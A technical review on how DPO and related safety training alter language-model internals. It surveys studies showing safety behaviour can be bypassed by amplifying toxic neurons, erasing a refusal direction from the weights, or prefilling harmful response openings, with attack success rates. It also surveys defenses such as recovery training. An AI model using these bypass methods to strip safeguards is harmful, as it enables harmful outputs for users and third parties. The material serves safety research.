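Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, investigated which of these DPO does in GPT-2-medium. They first trained a toxicity probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's final residual stream whether a comment is toxic. They trained it on 90% of a set of 561,808 labeled comments, and it was 94% accurate on the rest. The probe's weights form a direction in the stream. The researchers then searched for value vectors that point in a similar direction and found 128 toxic vectors, the strongest of which promote swearwords, insults and sexual terms.

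They then tested whether these vectors affect what the model writes. GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, and an automated rater scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The unmodified model averaged 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the final residual stream lowered the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

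The DPO dataset contained 24,576 pairs built from sentences in Wikipedia articles. The chosen response was GPT-2's ordinary continuation of the sentence, and the rejected response was a continuation steered towards toxicity with the probe. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Fluency declined slightly, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

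DPO barely changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. This includes the toxic value vectors, which would still promote the same words if their neurons fired, but those neurons fired less on the prompts that used to provoke toxic text.

These neurons fired less after DPO because the residual stream had shifted before it reached them. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. It comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, most of them belonging to neurons that are inactive on these prompts. Those value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contribute to it because an inactive neuron has a small negative activation, which reverses the sign of its value vector's contribution. For illustration, suppose 10,000 neurons each have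 an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 against the offset. Each neuron then adds 0.0001 along the offset, and together they add 1.

#### Bringing the toxicity back

If DPO leaves the toxic vectors intact, amplifying them should make the model toxic again. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of the seven most toxic value vectors by ten. Average toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity stayed at 23.3.

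The table shows how this could work for one neuron, using invented key products.

| State of the model | Key product $k\cdot x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| After DPO, with the stream shifted | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| After DPO, with the key multiplied by ten | 3.0 | 3.00 |

DPO cuts the neuron's contribution to about a seventh of its original size. Scaling the key then raises the contribution to more than twice its original size, although the value vector stays the same throughout.

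Multiplying a neuron's key by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the key product, so the scaling doesn't enlarge the region of the stream in which the toxic neurons fire, as the paper describes it. If the key product is −0.3, for instance, the activation is −0.11, and scaling the key by ten brings the activation closer to zero. The scaling amplifies neurons that still fire. Its success suggests that DPO had turned these seven neurons down on many of the prompts without switching them off.

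The experiment shows that the toxic vectors can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked by suppressing them, because amplifying seven toxic vectors tenfold would probably make the model more toxic regardless of how DPO had reduced its toxicity. The design is also somewhat circular, since the probe that identified the toxic vectors also steered the rejected responses that DPO trained against.

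### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, directly tested whether quieting the toxic neurons explains DPO's effect. They trained GPT-2-medium and three larger models with DPO on the same 24,576 pairs. They then used activation patching on each original model, which means replacing the activations of selected neurons with values from another model and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The replacement values were the neurons' average activations after DPO. If the explanation is right, patching only the toxic neurons should reduce the original model's toxicity about as much as DPO does.

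The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 1, this time according to a different automated classifier.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with the 256 most toxic neurons patched | Original with all four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

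In GPT-2, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.335 and patching the toxic neurons lowered it by 0.080, or 24% of the full effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The narrower set of neurons whose value vectors clearly promote toxic words accounted for under 2% of the effect in each of the three larger models.

#### The four groups of neurons

Most of DPO's effect on toxicity comes from small shifts in activations across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points in the toxic direction. Lowering the activation therefore reduces the contribution if the vector points towards toxicity, and raising it does so if the vector points away. For example, a neuron with a value of 1 in the toxic direction and an activation of 0.50 contributes 0.50, and lowering the activation to 0.49 removes 0.01. A neuron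 with a value of −1 and an activation of −0.10 contributes 0.10, and raising the activation to −0.09 also removes 0.01.

Yang and colleagues took the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO and sorted them into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. In Llama, each group held about a quarter of these neurons. In GPT-2, 90% of them had negative activations. Lee and colleagues had considered only toxic vectors with positive activations.

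In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did. In Llama and Gemma, it reproduced only about 85% and 94% of DPO's effect. The paper describes these results as matching or exceeding DPO, which overstates the Llama result. The shortfall may come from changes in attention, which the patching ignores, or from using average activations instead of those each prompt would produce.

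The groups only loosely identify where DPO acts, because together they contain every MLP neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, depending on the model. The contribution of nearly all the other neurons rose, partly offsetting the reduction. Patching only the neurons whose contribution fell avoids this offset, which is probably why it could reduce toxicity more than DPO did. But patching also made GPT-2 worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences, lowering its score on one measure from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas DPO had left it at 0.195.

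A second experiment, which used nothing from the DPO model, supports the idea of small, widespread shifts. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Toxicity ended at or below the DPO level in all four models. Sentence continuation again got somewhat worse, with Llama's score falling from 0.225 to 0.196. Small shifts across the network are therefore enough to produce an effect as large as DPO's, though DPO could still work partly in other ways.

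#### What survives of the original explanation

The claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a small set of toxic neurons has not held up. Even in GPT-2, the model on which the claim was based, this reduction accounts for only a quarter of DPO's effect.

There is still good evidence for the more important claim, that DPO reduces toxic language by bypassing the components that produce it rather than removing them. In all four models, the value vectors from before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

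Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. The first claim follows from their measurements. The second is a prediction, because their main experiments make models less toxic, and the test of scaling up the toxic keys has been run only on GPT-2. Larger models could be more or less resistant to disruption.

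The researchers' four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three toxic directions in GPT-2, many value vectors pointed towards one and away from another, so the division into four groups no longer held. This doesn't affect their finding that the toxic neurons explain little, because they measured that from the model's output.

### From toxic words to refusals

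Evidence about swearwords may not carry over to safety training for chat models, which mostly aims to make the model recognize a harmful request and respond differently to it. Whether to refuse depends on what the user wants, and a harmful answer may contain no offensive words. Instructions for making a poison, for example, can read like a recipe.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal using small models and an artificial language. Each input combines a task with something to perform it on, and only the combination can be unsafe. In English terms, designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not. Safety training taught the models to carry out safe combinations and to output a single "null" token, representing a refusal, for unsafe ones. The researchers compared SFT, DPO and unlearning,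 which trains a model towards the good response and directly against the bad one.

All three methods made a small change to the MLP weights that strongly affected unsafe inputs and hardly affected safe ones. This change moved the unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights barely used, so the model's activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

To test whether this weight change controls refusal, Jain and colleagues multiplied it by different amounts before adding it to the original weights. As the multiplier rose from 0 to 1, the model's behavior changed mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. So, much as with toxicity, the safety behavior was a small addition to a model that otherwise worked as before, and reducing that addition removed the refusals.

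The same account explains how jailbreaks succeed in these models. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and the safety change in the weights had almost no effect on them. On the DPO model, attacks succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the type of attack. Jain and colleagues examined only successful attacks, so their analysis can't be used to predict which prompts will succeed.

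Real models showed some of the same patterns. Safe and unsafe instructions formed more clearly separated clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 than in the pretrained versions. But the chat versions also had other training, such as learning to follow instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the separation came from safety training, let alone from DPO.

#### A direction that controls refusal

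In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 finished chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations on the two sets. This gave a candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate examples.

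When the researchers erased that direction from all of a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B said it couldn't list three benefits of yoga because yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Editing the weights can also erase the direction permanently. On 159 HarmBench requests, this raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7% to 79%. For Llama-2 7B, the rate rose from 0% to 23% with the default system prompt and to 80% without it. The edit involved no additional training and no examples of harmful answers, so the knowledge needed to comply must already have been in the weights.

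Lee and colleagues amplified components that produce toxic text, while Arditi and colleagues removed one that makes the model refuse. In both cases, a small change inside the model was enough to recover behavior that safety training had suppressed. Someone who can only send prompts can't make either change, but anyone who downloads the weights can, so researchers have developed defenses for released weights.

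#### Whether one direction is enough

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* later examined how activations shifted when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to refuse jailbreaks. It found one dominant direction that tracked refusal, and erasing that direction in a late layer left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. It also found smaller directions that responded to common features of jailbreaks, such as hypothetical framing or a mention of ChatGPT.

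One of the smaller directions responded to prompts that set up an imaginary scenario and called for a cheerful opening. Such prompts are typical of PAIR, the attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt. Erasing this direction removed the model's learned ability to refuse PAIR prompts but left its refusals of other attacks intact. The model had apparently learned in training to treat the style of PAIR prompts as a warning sign, separately from the harmful request itself.

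A defense that relies on style should fail when the style changes. To test this, the researchers had another model rephrase harmful prompts to avoid the words that contributed most to refusal. After the model was trained on 160 examples of each attack, these rephrased prompts still succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 5% or less for the four standard attacks. Adding jailbreaks to the training data can therefore lower the measured ASR partly by teaching the model what those jailbreaks look like.

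Other studies also found that several directions matter. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger et al. (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for unclear requests. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were closer to each other than to the rest. But adding any of the 11 produced the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a shared core of features that drives refusal, and to features specific to each kind that shape its wording.

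This leaves the original result largely intact. A single direction can be enough to turn refusal off even if many features help to turn it on. For judging a safety-trained model, the vulnerability of that direction probably matters more than how many features contribute to it.

It is unclear whether a jailbroken model fails to detect the harm or detects it and answers anyway. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, successful jailbreaks looked like safe inputs, which suggests that the model fails to detect the harm. But *Minionese* also describes a study by Zhao et al. (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhao et al. found the harmfulness direction at the user's instruction, whereas Jain and colleagues measured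 activations around the point where the model starts its output. A model could represent the request as harmful while reading it and then fail to refuse. If the model doesn't detect the harm, the preference pairs need a wider range of harmful prompts, but if it detects the harm and fails to refuse, more prompts of the same kind may do little.

### Whether SFT or RLHF changes more

These weaknesses would be a reason to avoid DPO if another training method didn't have them. So far there is little sign of one.

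Jain and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they used each method to train the same models on the same task. SFT, DPO and unlearning all produced the same kind of weight change, but DPO and unlearning separated safe from unsafe inputs more clearly than SFT did. Both also made the models less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and made attacks harder to construct. On this evidence, DPO is the stronger of the two common methods, but it works in the same way as SFT. The models were tiny and the refusal was a single token, so the ranking might not hold for a real chat model, whose refusals vary in wording and may depend heavily on their opening words.

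The 13 chat models provide broader but less controlled evidence. Arditi and colleagues classify the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the Llama and Gemma models as aligned by preference optimization, which includes both RLHF and DPO. Every model had a direction whose removal disabled refusal. The default system prompt protected Llama-2 far more than Qwen, but these families differ in much more than their safety training.

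*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found one internal difference between SFT and DPO. The researchers counted the independent directions needed to describe most of the shift in activations at each layer. The shift was fairly simple with both methods, but in the last layer the number fell to one for SFT, while for DPO it kept rising. They suggest that training on pairs leads to more varied outputs. But the DPO data paired prompts with helpful answers and with refusals that included disclaimers, so either the data or the loss could explain the difference. A more complex shift also isn't necessarily harder to undo.

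Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training in particular might leave so much of a model intact because the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which DPO shares with RLHF, could favor tiny changes spread over many weights. They contrast their result with an earlier study in which ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, made concentrated changes in a model's late layers. But the earlier study used artificial tasks, and even there the fine-tuning worked by adding "wrappers" around existing abilities. A short training run at a low learning rate would also leave most weights close to where they started. Training one model on the same data with and without the penalty, then comparing the weights, would separate these explanations.

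None of these studies compares the internals of the same chat model trained with RLHF and with DPO. Yang and colleagues expect that RLHF and SFT would also produce widespread small shifts, but they left testing this for future work. RLHF might behave differently, since it trains on the model's own current outputs and could suppress a wider range of harmful responses, though that wouldn't mean it removes the model's ability to produce them.

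### Editing out the toxic directions

A more direct way to remove an ability is to change the weights that produce it. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) did this for toxic language with a method called ProFS, described in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. ProFS needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences but no training.

The method runs the model on both sentences in each pair and takes the difference between their activations. From these differences it removes the component that reflects common words such as "the" and "and", because the model needs that component to write at all. It then finds the few directions along which the remaining differences are largest. In GPT-2-medium, the top two mostly corresponded to swearwords and insults, while the next two corresponded to topics such as politics. Finally, it removes the toxic directions from the value vectors in the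 upper layers:

$$W_{\text{edited}}=(I-P)\,W$$

$W$ is the matrix of a layer's value vectors, $P$ is the projection onto the toxic directions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose a value vector is (3, 1), where the first entry is toxicity and the second is everything else. ProFS changes it to (0, 1). If the neuron's activation is then raised to 3.0, the layer adds (0, 3) to the residual stream. After DPO, the value vector would still be close to (3, 1), and the same activation would add about (9, 3).

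In this sense ProFS removes something that DPO leaves in place. It also worked well with little data, cutting GPT-2-medium's toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8% with 500 pairs, while DPO reached only 36.4% with 2,000. But 2,000 pairs is too few to show how far DPO can reduce toxicity. With the full set of 24,576 pairs, DPO cut toxicity by 54% in Lee and colleagues' experiment and by 61% in Yang and colleagues', compared with 44% for ProFS. The studies scored toxicity somewhat differently, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but they are no evidence that ProFS leaves a model less toxic than full DPO training does.

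ProFS has a clearer advantage when the labels are unreliable. It worked almost as well with half of the pairs' labels reversed, which would badly disrupt DPO training. Reversing a pair's labels only changes the sign of the difference, and ProFS removes the whole line along which the difference lies. It doesn't use the labels to learn which end of the line is toxic, so it also removes anything useful the model expressed along that line. The choice of directions therefore matters a lot. When the researchers left out the step that protects common words, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from 32.5 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

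Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a single DPO step with the noise removed. They found that the first DPO gradient overlaps substantially with the toxic directions, and that the overlap is greater in later layers and with more preference pairs. This comparison covers only the start of training. DPO's effect could be quite different after many steps, when the weights of the pairs have changed.

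Whether the edit is harder to reverse than DPO is unknown. The edited value vectors can no longer write in the chosen directions, so scaling up their keys shouldn't bring all the toxicity back. But the method edits only the MLPs in the upper layers, so attention and the lower layers can still write in those directions, and the 26.8% of toxicity that remains shows that the model has other routes to toxic text. Uppaal and colleagues measured the edited models' toxicity but did not try to restore it in their main experiments. Running the key-scaling test on both versions of GPT-2 would be a simple first comparison, and brief further training on toxic text would be a stricter one.

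The approach is also unlikely to carry over from toxic words to harmful requests. Swearwords have directions largely of their own, and a model can do without these words. The knowledge behind a dangerous answer overlaps with ordinary chemistry, medicine or programming, so removing it would probably damage many harmless answers. Arditi and colleagues used essentially the same operation, aimed at a different direction, to disable refusal. So far, deleting a model's refusals this way has been far easier than deleting the knowledge that the refusals protect.

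## How far into a response the safety training reaches

Erasing the refusal direction requires access to a model's weights. Changing how a response begins can also get around refusals, if safety training changed the model's predictions mostly for the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

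On the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat started its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B's chat version started with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the base models, which have no safety training, a refusal opening to continue. Without an opening, the base Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. The rate fell to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma-7B, the longer opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

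A base model can already finish a refusal once it has been started, presumably because most refusals in its pretraining text carry on as refusals. Safety training can therefore make a model look almost completely safe just by changing how its responses start.

### Comparing a model with its base, token by token

To see whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to a chat model and its base model. At each position $k$, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

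$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

Neither chat model had been trained with DPO. Their developers report that both went through SFT and then RLHF, and Qi and colleagues used only SFT in their own training. The original evidence for shallow alignment is therefore not direct evidence about DPO.

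Llama 3.1 is more relevant to this report because Meta used both SFT and DPO in its post-training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter version. On harmful prompts, its KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later.

A low divergence late in a response doesn't necessarily mean that safety training had little effect there. If the next word is obvious, both models will predict it, and the divergence will be small regardless of the training. A high divergence doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. Qi and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that the measure shows that two models differ but not which is safer.

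*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in a planned order. For 200 rejected responses, the researchers measured how strongly training had suppressed each token, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the ordered version. Standard DPO therefore had some effect well past the opening, and changing the order of the data nearly tripled it. The ordered version also resisted prefilling better, which the paper attributes to the deeper suppression. However, the rejected responses came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the effect may be smaller on other kinds of harmful text.

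### Why later tokens may learn less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that safety behavior is shallow because of how SFT and DPO train a model. A language model writes each token to fit the ones before it, so a response that starts as a refusal or as compliance tends to continue that way, which they call autoregressive consistency. This makes later tokens easy to predict, and training changes a prediction very little if the model is already confident in it.

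For example, suppose a model is asked to write a message mocking a classmate's stammer, and it can open with only "Sorry" or "Sure". After "Sorry" it almost always writes "I", and after "Sure" it almost always writes "here's". The table gives invented probabilities and the resulting push on each token's score, where a positive push makes the token more likely. The DPO column omits the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for every token in a pair.

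| Token | Probability before training | Push from SFT on the refusal | Push from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" as the opening | 0.10 | +0.90 | +1.00 |
| "Sure" as the opening | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| "I" after "Sorry" | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| "here's" after "Sure" | 0.98 | 0 | −0.02 |

With SFT, the push on a token in the refusal is one minus its probability, so it is close to zero for "I", which already has a high probability. DPO also trains on the harmful answer, but "here's" gets only a fiftieth of the push that "Sure" does. If training stops when the model opens with "Sure" only 0.1% of the time but still follows "Sure" with "here's" 97% of the time, the model will look safe in ordinary testing. But if something else supplies the word "Sure", the model will continue the harmful answer much as it did before training.

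#### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for both losses. Their main assumption is that, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token in the training responses, both harmful answers and refusals, a probability above $1-\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$. They also assume limits on the size of each gradient and on how sharply the model's scores and probabilities change with its weights. Under these conditions, the gradient from positions after $t_c$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and predictions there stay close to the base model's throughout training.

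The assumption of near certainty is much stronger than what the researchers observed. For 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, they measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off. The researchers say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption, and they argue that a probability of around 0.5 is already high for open-ended text. In the example above, a probability of 0.5 for "here's" would raise its push from 0.02 to 0.50, half the push on the opening word. Real responses mix near-certain tokens with open choices, so the model probably learns less from later tokens on average, though not close to nothing.

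The theorem also requires a low learning rate, and the limit gets lower as the number of steps increases, which keeps the total change in the weights small. The theorem therefore shows that later predictions barely change in a short enough run, but it doesn't establish what happens in a long one. Under DPO, the push against "here's" grows as its probability falls, so suppression that starts slowly can speed up. But the push on the opening words stays at 1, so training can also keep widening the margin on those words.

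Finally, the proof starts from a base model, whereas DPO usually follows SFT, and Lyu and colleagues trained all their models with SFT. The DPO half of the argument is therefore only theoretical. Menezes and colleagues' second DPO run, part of the evidence on preference pairs, seems to conflict with it. That run made whole refusals more probable, but the model still opened with compliance. They didn't measure the gain at each token, so their result can't show whether DPO favors the opening.

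#### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues also blame weak gradients late in the response, but for different reasons. They argue first that later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilutes the training signal. Second, they argue that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many parts of the loss. The second reason is plausible, but the first is doubtful because a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers and can attend directly to any earlier one.

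They look for where safety training is incomplete by examining "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In the top predictions for harmful prompts with a compliant opening, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 later. For ordinary prompts, the counts were about 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

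The interpretation is hard to accept as it stands because any token that safety training suppresses becomes base-favored by definition, so the count rises both when training works and when it falls short. The counts also came from the base version of Llama 3.1 and the chat version of Llama 3, so part of the difference could come from the change in model generation.

The experiment built on this idea is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its response, the researchers ran the base model alongside it and lowered the score of each base-favored token:

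$$\text{new score}=\text{aligned score}-\alpha\,(\text{base score}-\text{aligned score})$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. When the first four tokens were fixed to a compliant opening, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

Suppose that, after such an opening, the base model scores a harmful continuation at 5.0, while the chat model scores it at 4.5 and a return to refusing at 3.0. If these are the only options and the base model doesn't favor refusing, the chat model continues harmfully 82% of the time. The correction with $\alpha=5$ lowers the harmful score to 2.0 and the rate to 27%. It only enlarges a difference that safety training had already produced, so its success suggests that the training affects later tokens, but too weakly to change what the model writes.

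The method requires running a second model for every token. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 68.0% to 66.8% and on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements, from 53.3% to 48.6%. To avoid running the second model, Bach and colleagues built a similar correction into the weights through further training. They report that this cut ASR by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

### Prefilling as a test of depth

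Prefilling is a behavioral test of the depth of safety training. The tester writes the opening of the response, and the model continues it. Repeating the test with longer openings shows how far into a response the model can still switch to a refusal. Prefilling is also a realistic attack, because anyone who runs an open model controls the text it continues.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI by starting its responses with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rate was zero with no prefilled tokens, 42.1% with 5, and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, which is much stronger evidence of shallow training than the KL divergence.

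More refusal training of the usual kind doesn't help. Lyu and colleagues further fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, with supervision, on plain pairs of harmful prompts and refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. Prefilling attacks on the resulting model succeeded 75.3% of the time with 25 prefilled tokens and 84.3% with 100.

They also introduced a variation in which the response starts as a refusal, a short harmful span interrupts it at a random position, and the model continues from there. The attack success rate was above 75% for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A model can therefore refuse for many tokens and still follow a harmful interruption. The usual definition would count such a response as deep, because the refusal lasted well beyond the opening.

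Anyone running these tests has to decide whether to show the judge the supplied text. If it is included, a hundred tokens of harmful instructions may be scored as a harmful answer even if the model then stops. Reporting ASR for several prefix lengths and reading a few of the continuations make this error easier to spot.

### Training the model to recover

The obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to give the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise they drew $k$ at random from 1 to a maximum depth $C$. They also mixed in the model's own answers to harmless instructions to preserve its usefulness.

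The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for prefixes of different lengths. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality.

| Maximum depth in training | 5 tokens (%) | 20 tokens (%) | 40 tokens (%) | 160 tokens (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 | 50.9 |
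| 25 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 50.7 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 49.5 |

The training works on prefixes of the lengths it covered and on somewhat longer ones. But the model trained to a depth of 5 tokens had little protection at 40 tokens, so the ability to recover doesn't automatically extend to the rest of the response. The deepest version lost only about two points on AlpacaEval, and scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests hardly changed. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

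The recipe uses SFT, but a developer could apply the same idea to preference pairs. Each pair would share a prompt and the start of a harmful answer. The chosen response would be a refusal, and the rejected response would be the rest of the harmful answer. Since both responses start after the same text, the model can't lower the loss by changing how it opens its reply. Training would instead target the point where the model has to switch from the harmful answer to a refusal.

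#### Whether depth protects against other attacks

Qi and colleagues expected deeper training to help against a wider range of attacks, because many attacks work by making a compliant opening more likely. The results partly support this. On AdvBench, the attack success rate for suffixes found by GCG fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. For an attack that tries many sampling settings and keeps the worst response, the success rate fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on one set of prompts and from 54.9% to 11.3% on another.

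Recovery training helped much less against Code Attack, which disguises the request as a programming task. The attack's success rate fell from 82.5% to 53.5%. One explanation is that the model never starts to refuse a disguised request or sees a reason to stop partway, so being better at recovering helps little. Qi and colleagues say their method isn't meant to stop every jailbreak.

Lyu and colleagues' interrupted refusals raise a more basic doubt because they closely resemble prefilling. The table compares three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, all with further SFT. Recovery training used a fixed prefix of 50 tokens. Insertion training placed harmful spans of the same length inside refusals, in each example at the position where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

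| Training | Prefilling, 25 tokens (%) | Prefilling, 100 tokens (%) | Interrupted refusal, 25 tokens (%) | Interrupted refusal, 100 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from a harmful insertion | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Recovery training cut the attack success rate (ASR) on both tests, but far more on the one that matched its training data. The gap was similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version trained on harmful openings had an ASR of 1.3% under prefilling and 18.3% on interrupted refusals, both at 25 tokens. The model seems to learn, in part, where harmful text is likely to appear, much as models trained on particular jailbreaks learn to recognize their style.

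Insertion training has the same limitation in milder form. On Gemma-2-9B, it did worse than ordinary recovery training under prefilling, with an ASR of 13.8% against 7.1% at 25 tokens. On Llama-2, it lowered ASR from 34.5% to 2.5% for GCG and to 1% or less for three other attacks. That comparison was with the original chat model, however, so some or all of the drop could come from additional refusal training rather than the insertions. Lyu and colleagues' main results don't include over-refusal rates. A model that learns to break off at any sign of danger might interrupt harmless answers about medicine or crime fiction. Prefilling a harmless answer with a few alarming words would be a simple way to check.

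### Losses that separate the parts of a response

Some researchers have changed the preference loss rather than only the data. DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits DPO's single comparison into two goals. One term trains the model to refuse, even when its response already contains part of a harmful answer, and the other lowers the probability of harmful content.

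The loss has separate terms for the refusal and the harmful answer because DPO nearly stops training on a pair once its margin is large, whichever response produced the margin. Suppose training lowers a harmful answer's log-probability by 60 and leaves the refusal's unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 6, so the refusal gets almost no further training, even though it has become no more likely. With separate terms, suppressing the harmful answer doesn't stop the training of the refusal.

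A weighted version of DOOR also gives more influence to the tokens that matter most for refusing. In "I'd rather not mock someone's stammer", for example, "not" affects the rest of the response more than "someone's" does. The safety training reaches further into a response because the model trains on partly harmful responses, not because of the weights. This design needs harmful text to train on and a reliable way to tell which tokens are decisive, since a poor choice would put more weight on stock phrases.

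*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) gives different weights to different parts of a response, whereas Balanced DPO weights each response as a whole. Weighting parts is useful when a response is only partly bad. Suppose a model reasons correctly that a request is dangerous and then answers it anyway. Ordinary DPO treats the entire response as rejected and pushes down the sound reasoning along with the harmful answer. A loss with separate weights can be written in general form as

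$$m=a_r\,m_r+a_f\,m_f$$

where $m_r$ and $m_f$ are the contributions of the reasoning and the final answer to the margin, and $a_r$ and $a_f$ are their weights. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the final answer gets three times the push per unit of log-probability. The push on the predictable tokens within each part would still be small, so the weights move training towards a later part of the response without removing the problem that Lyu and colleagues describe.

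SaLT-DPO (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately, so that careful reasoning can't offset a harmful answer in a single overall score. It reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.7% to 5.1% under prefilling. These low figures aren't directly comparable with those for recovery training, because prefilling results depend heavily on the prefix. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, one model's ASR rose from 3.8% to 20.9% as the prefix grew from 25 to 100 tokens. For a model that reasons before it answers, the results also depend on whether the supplied text replaces the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer.

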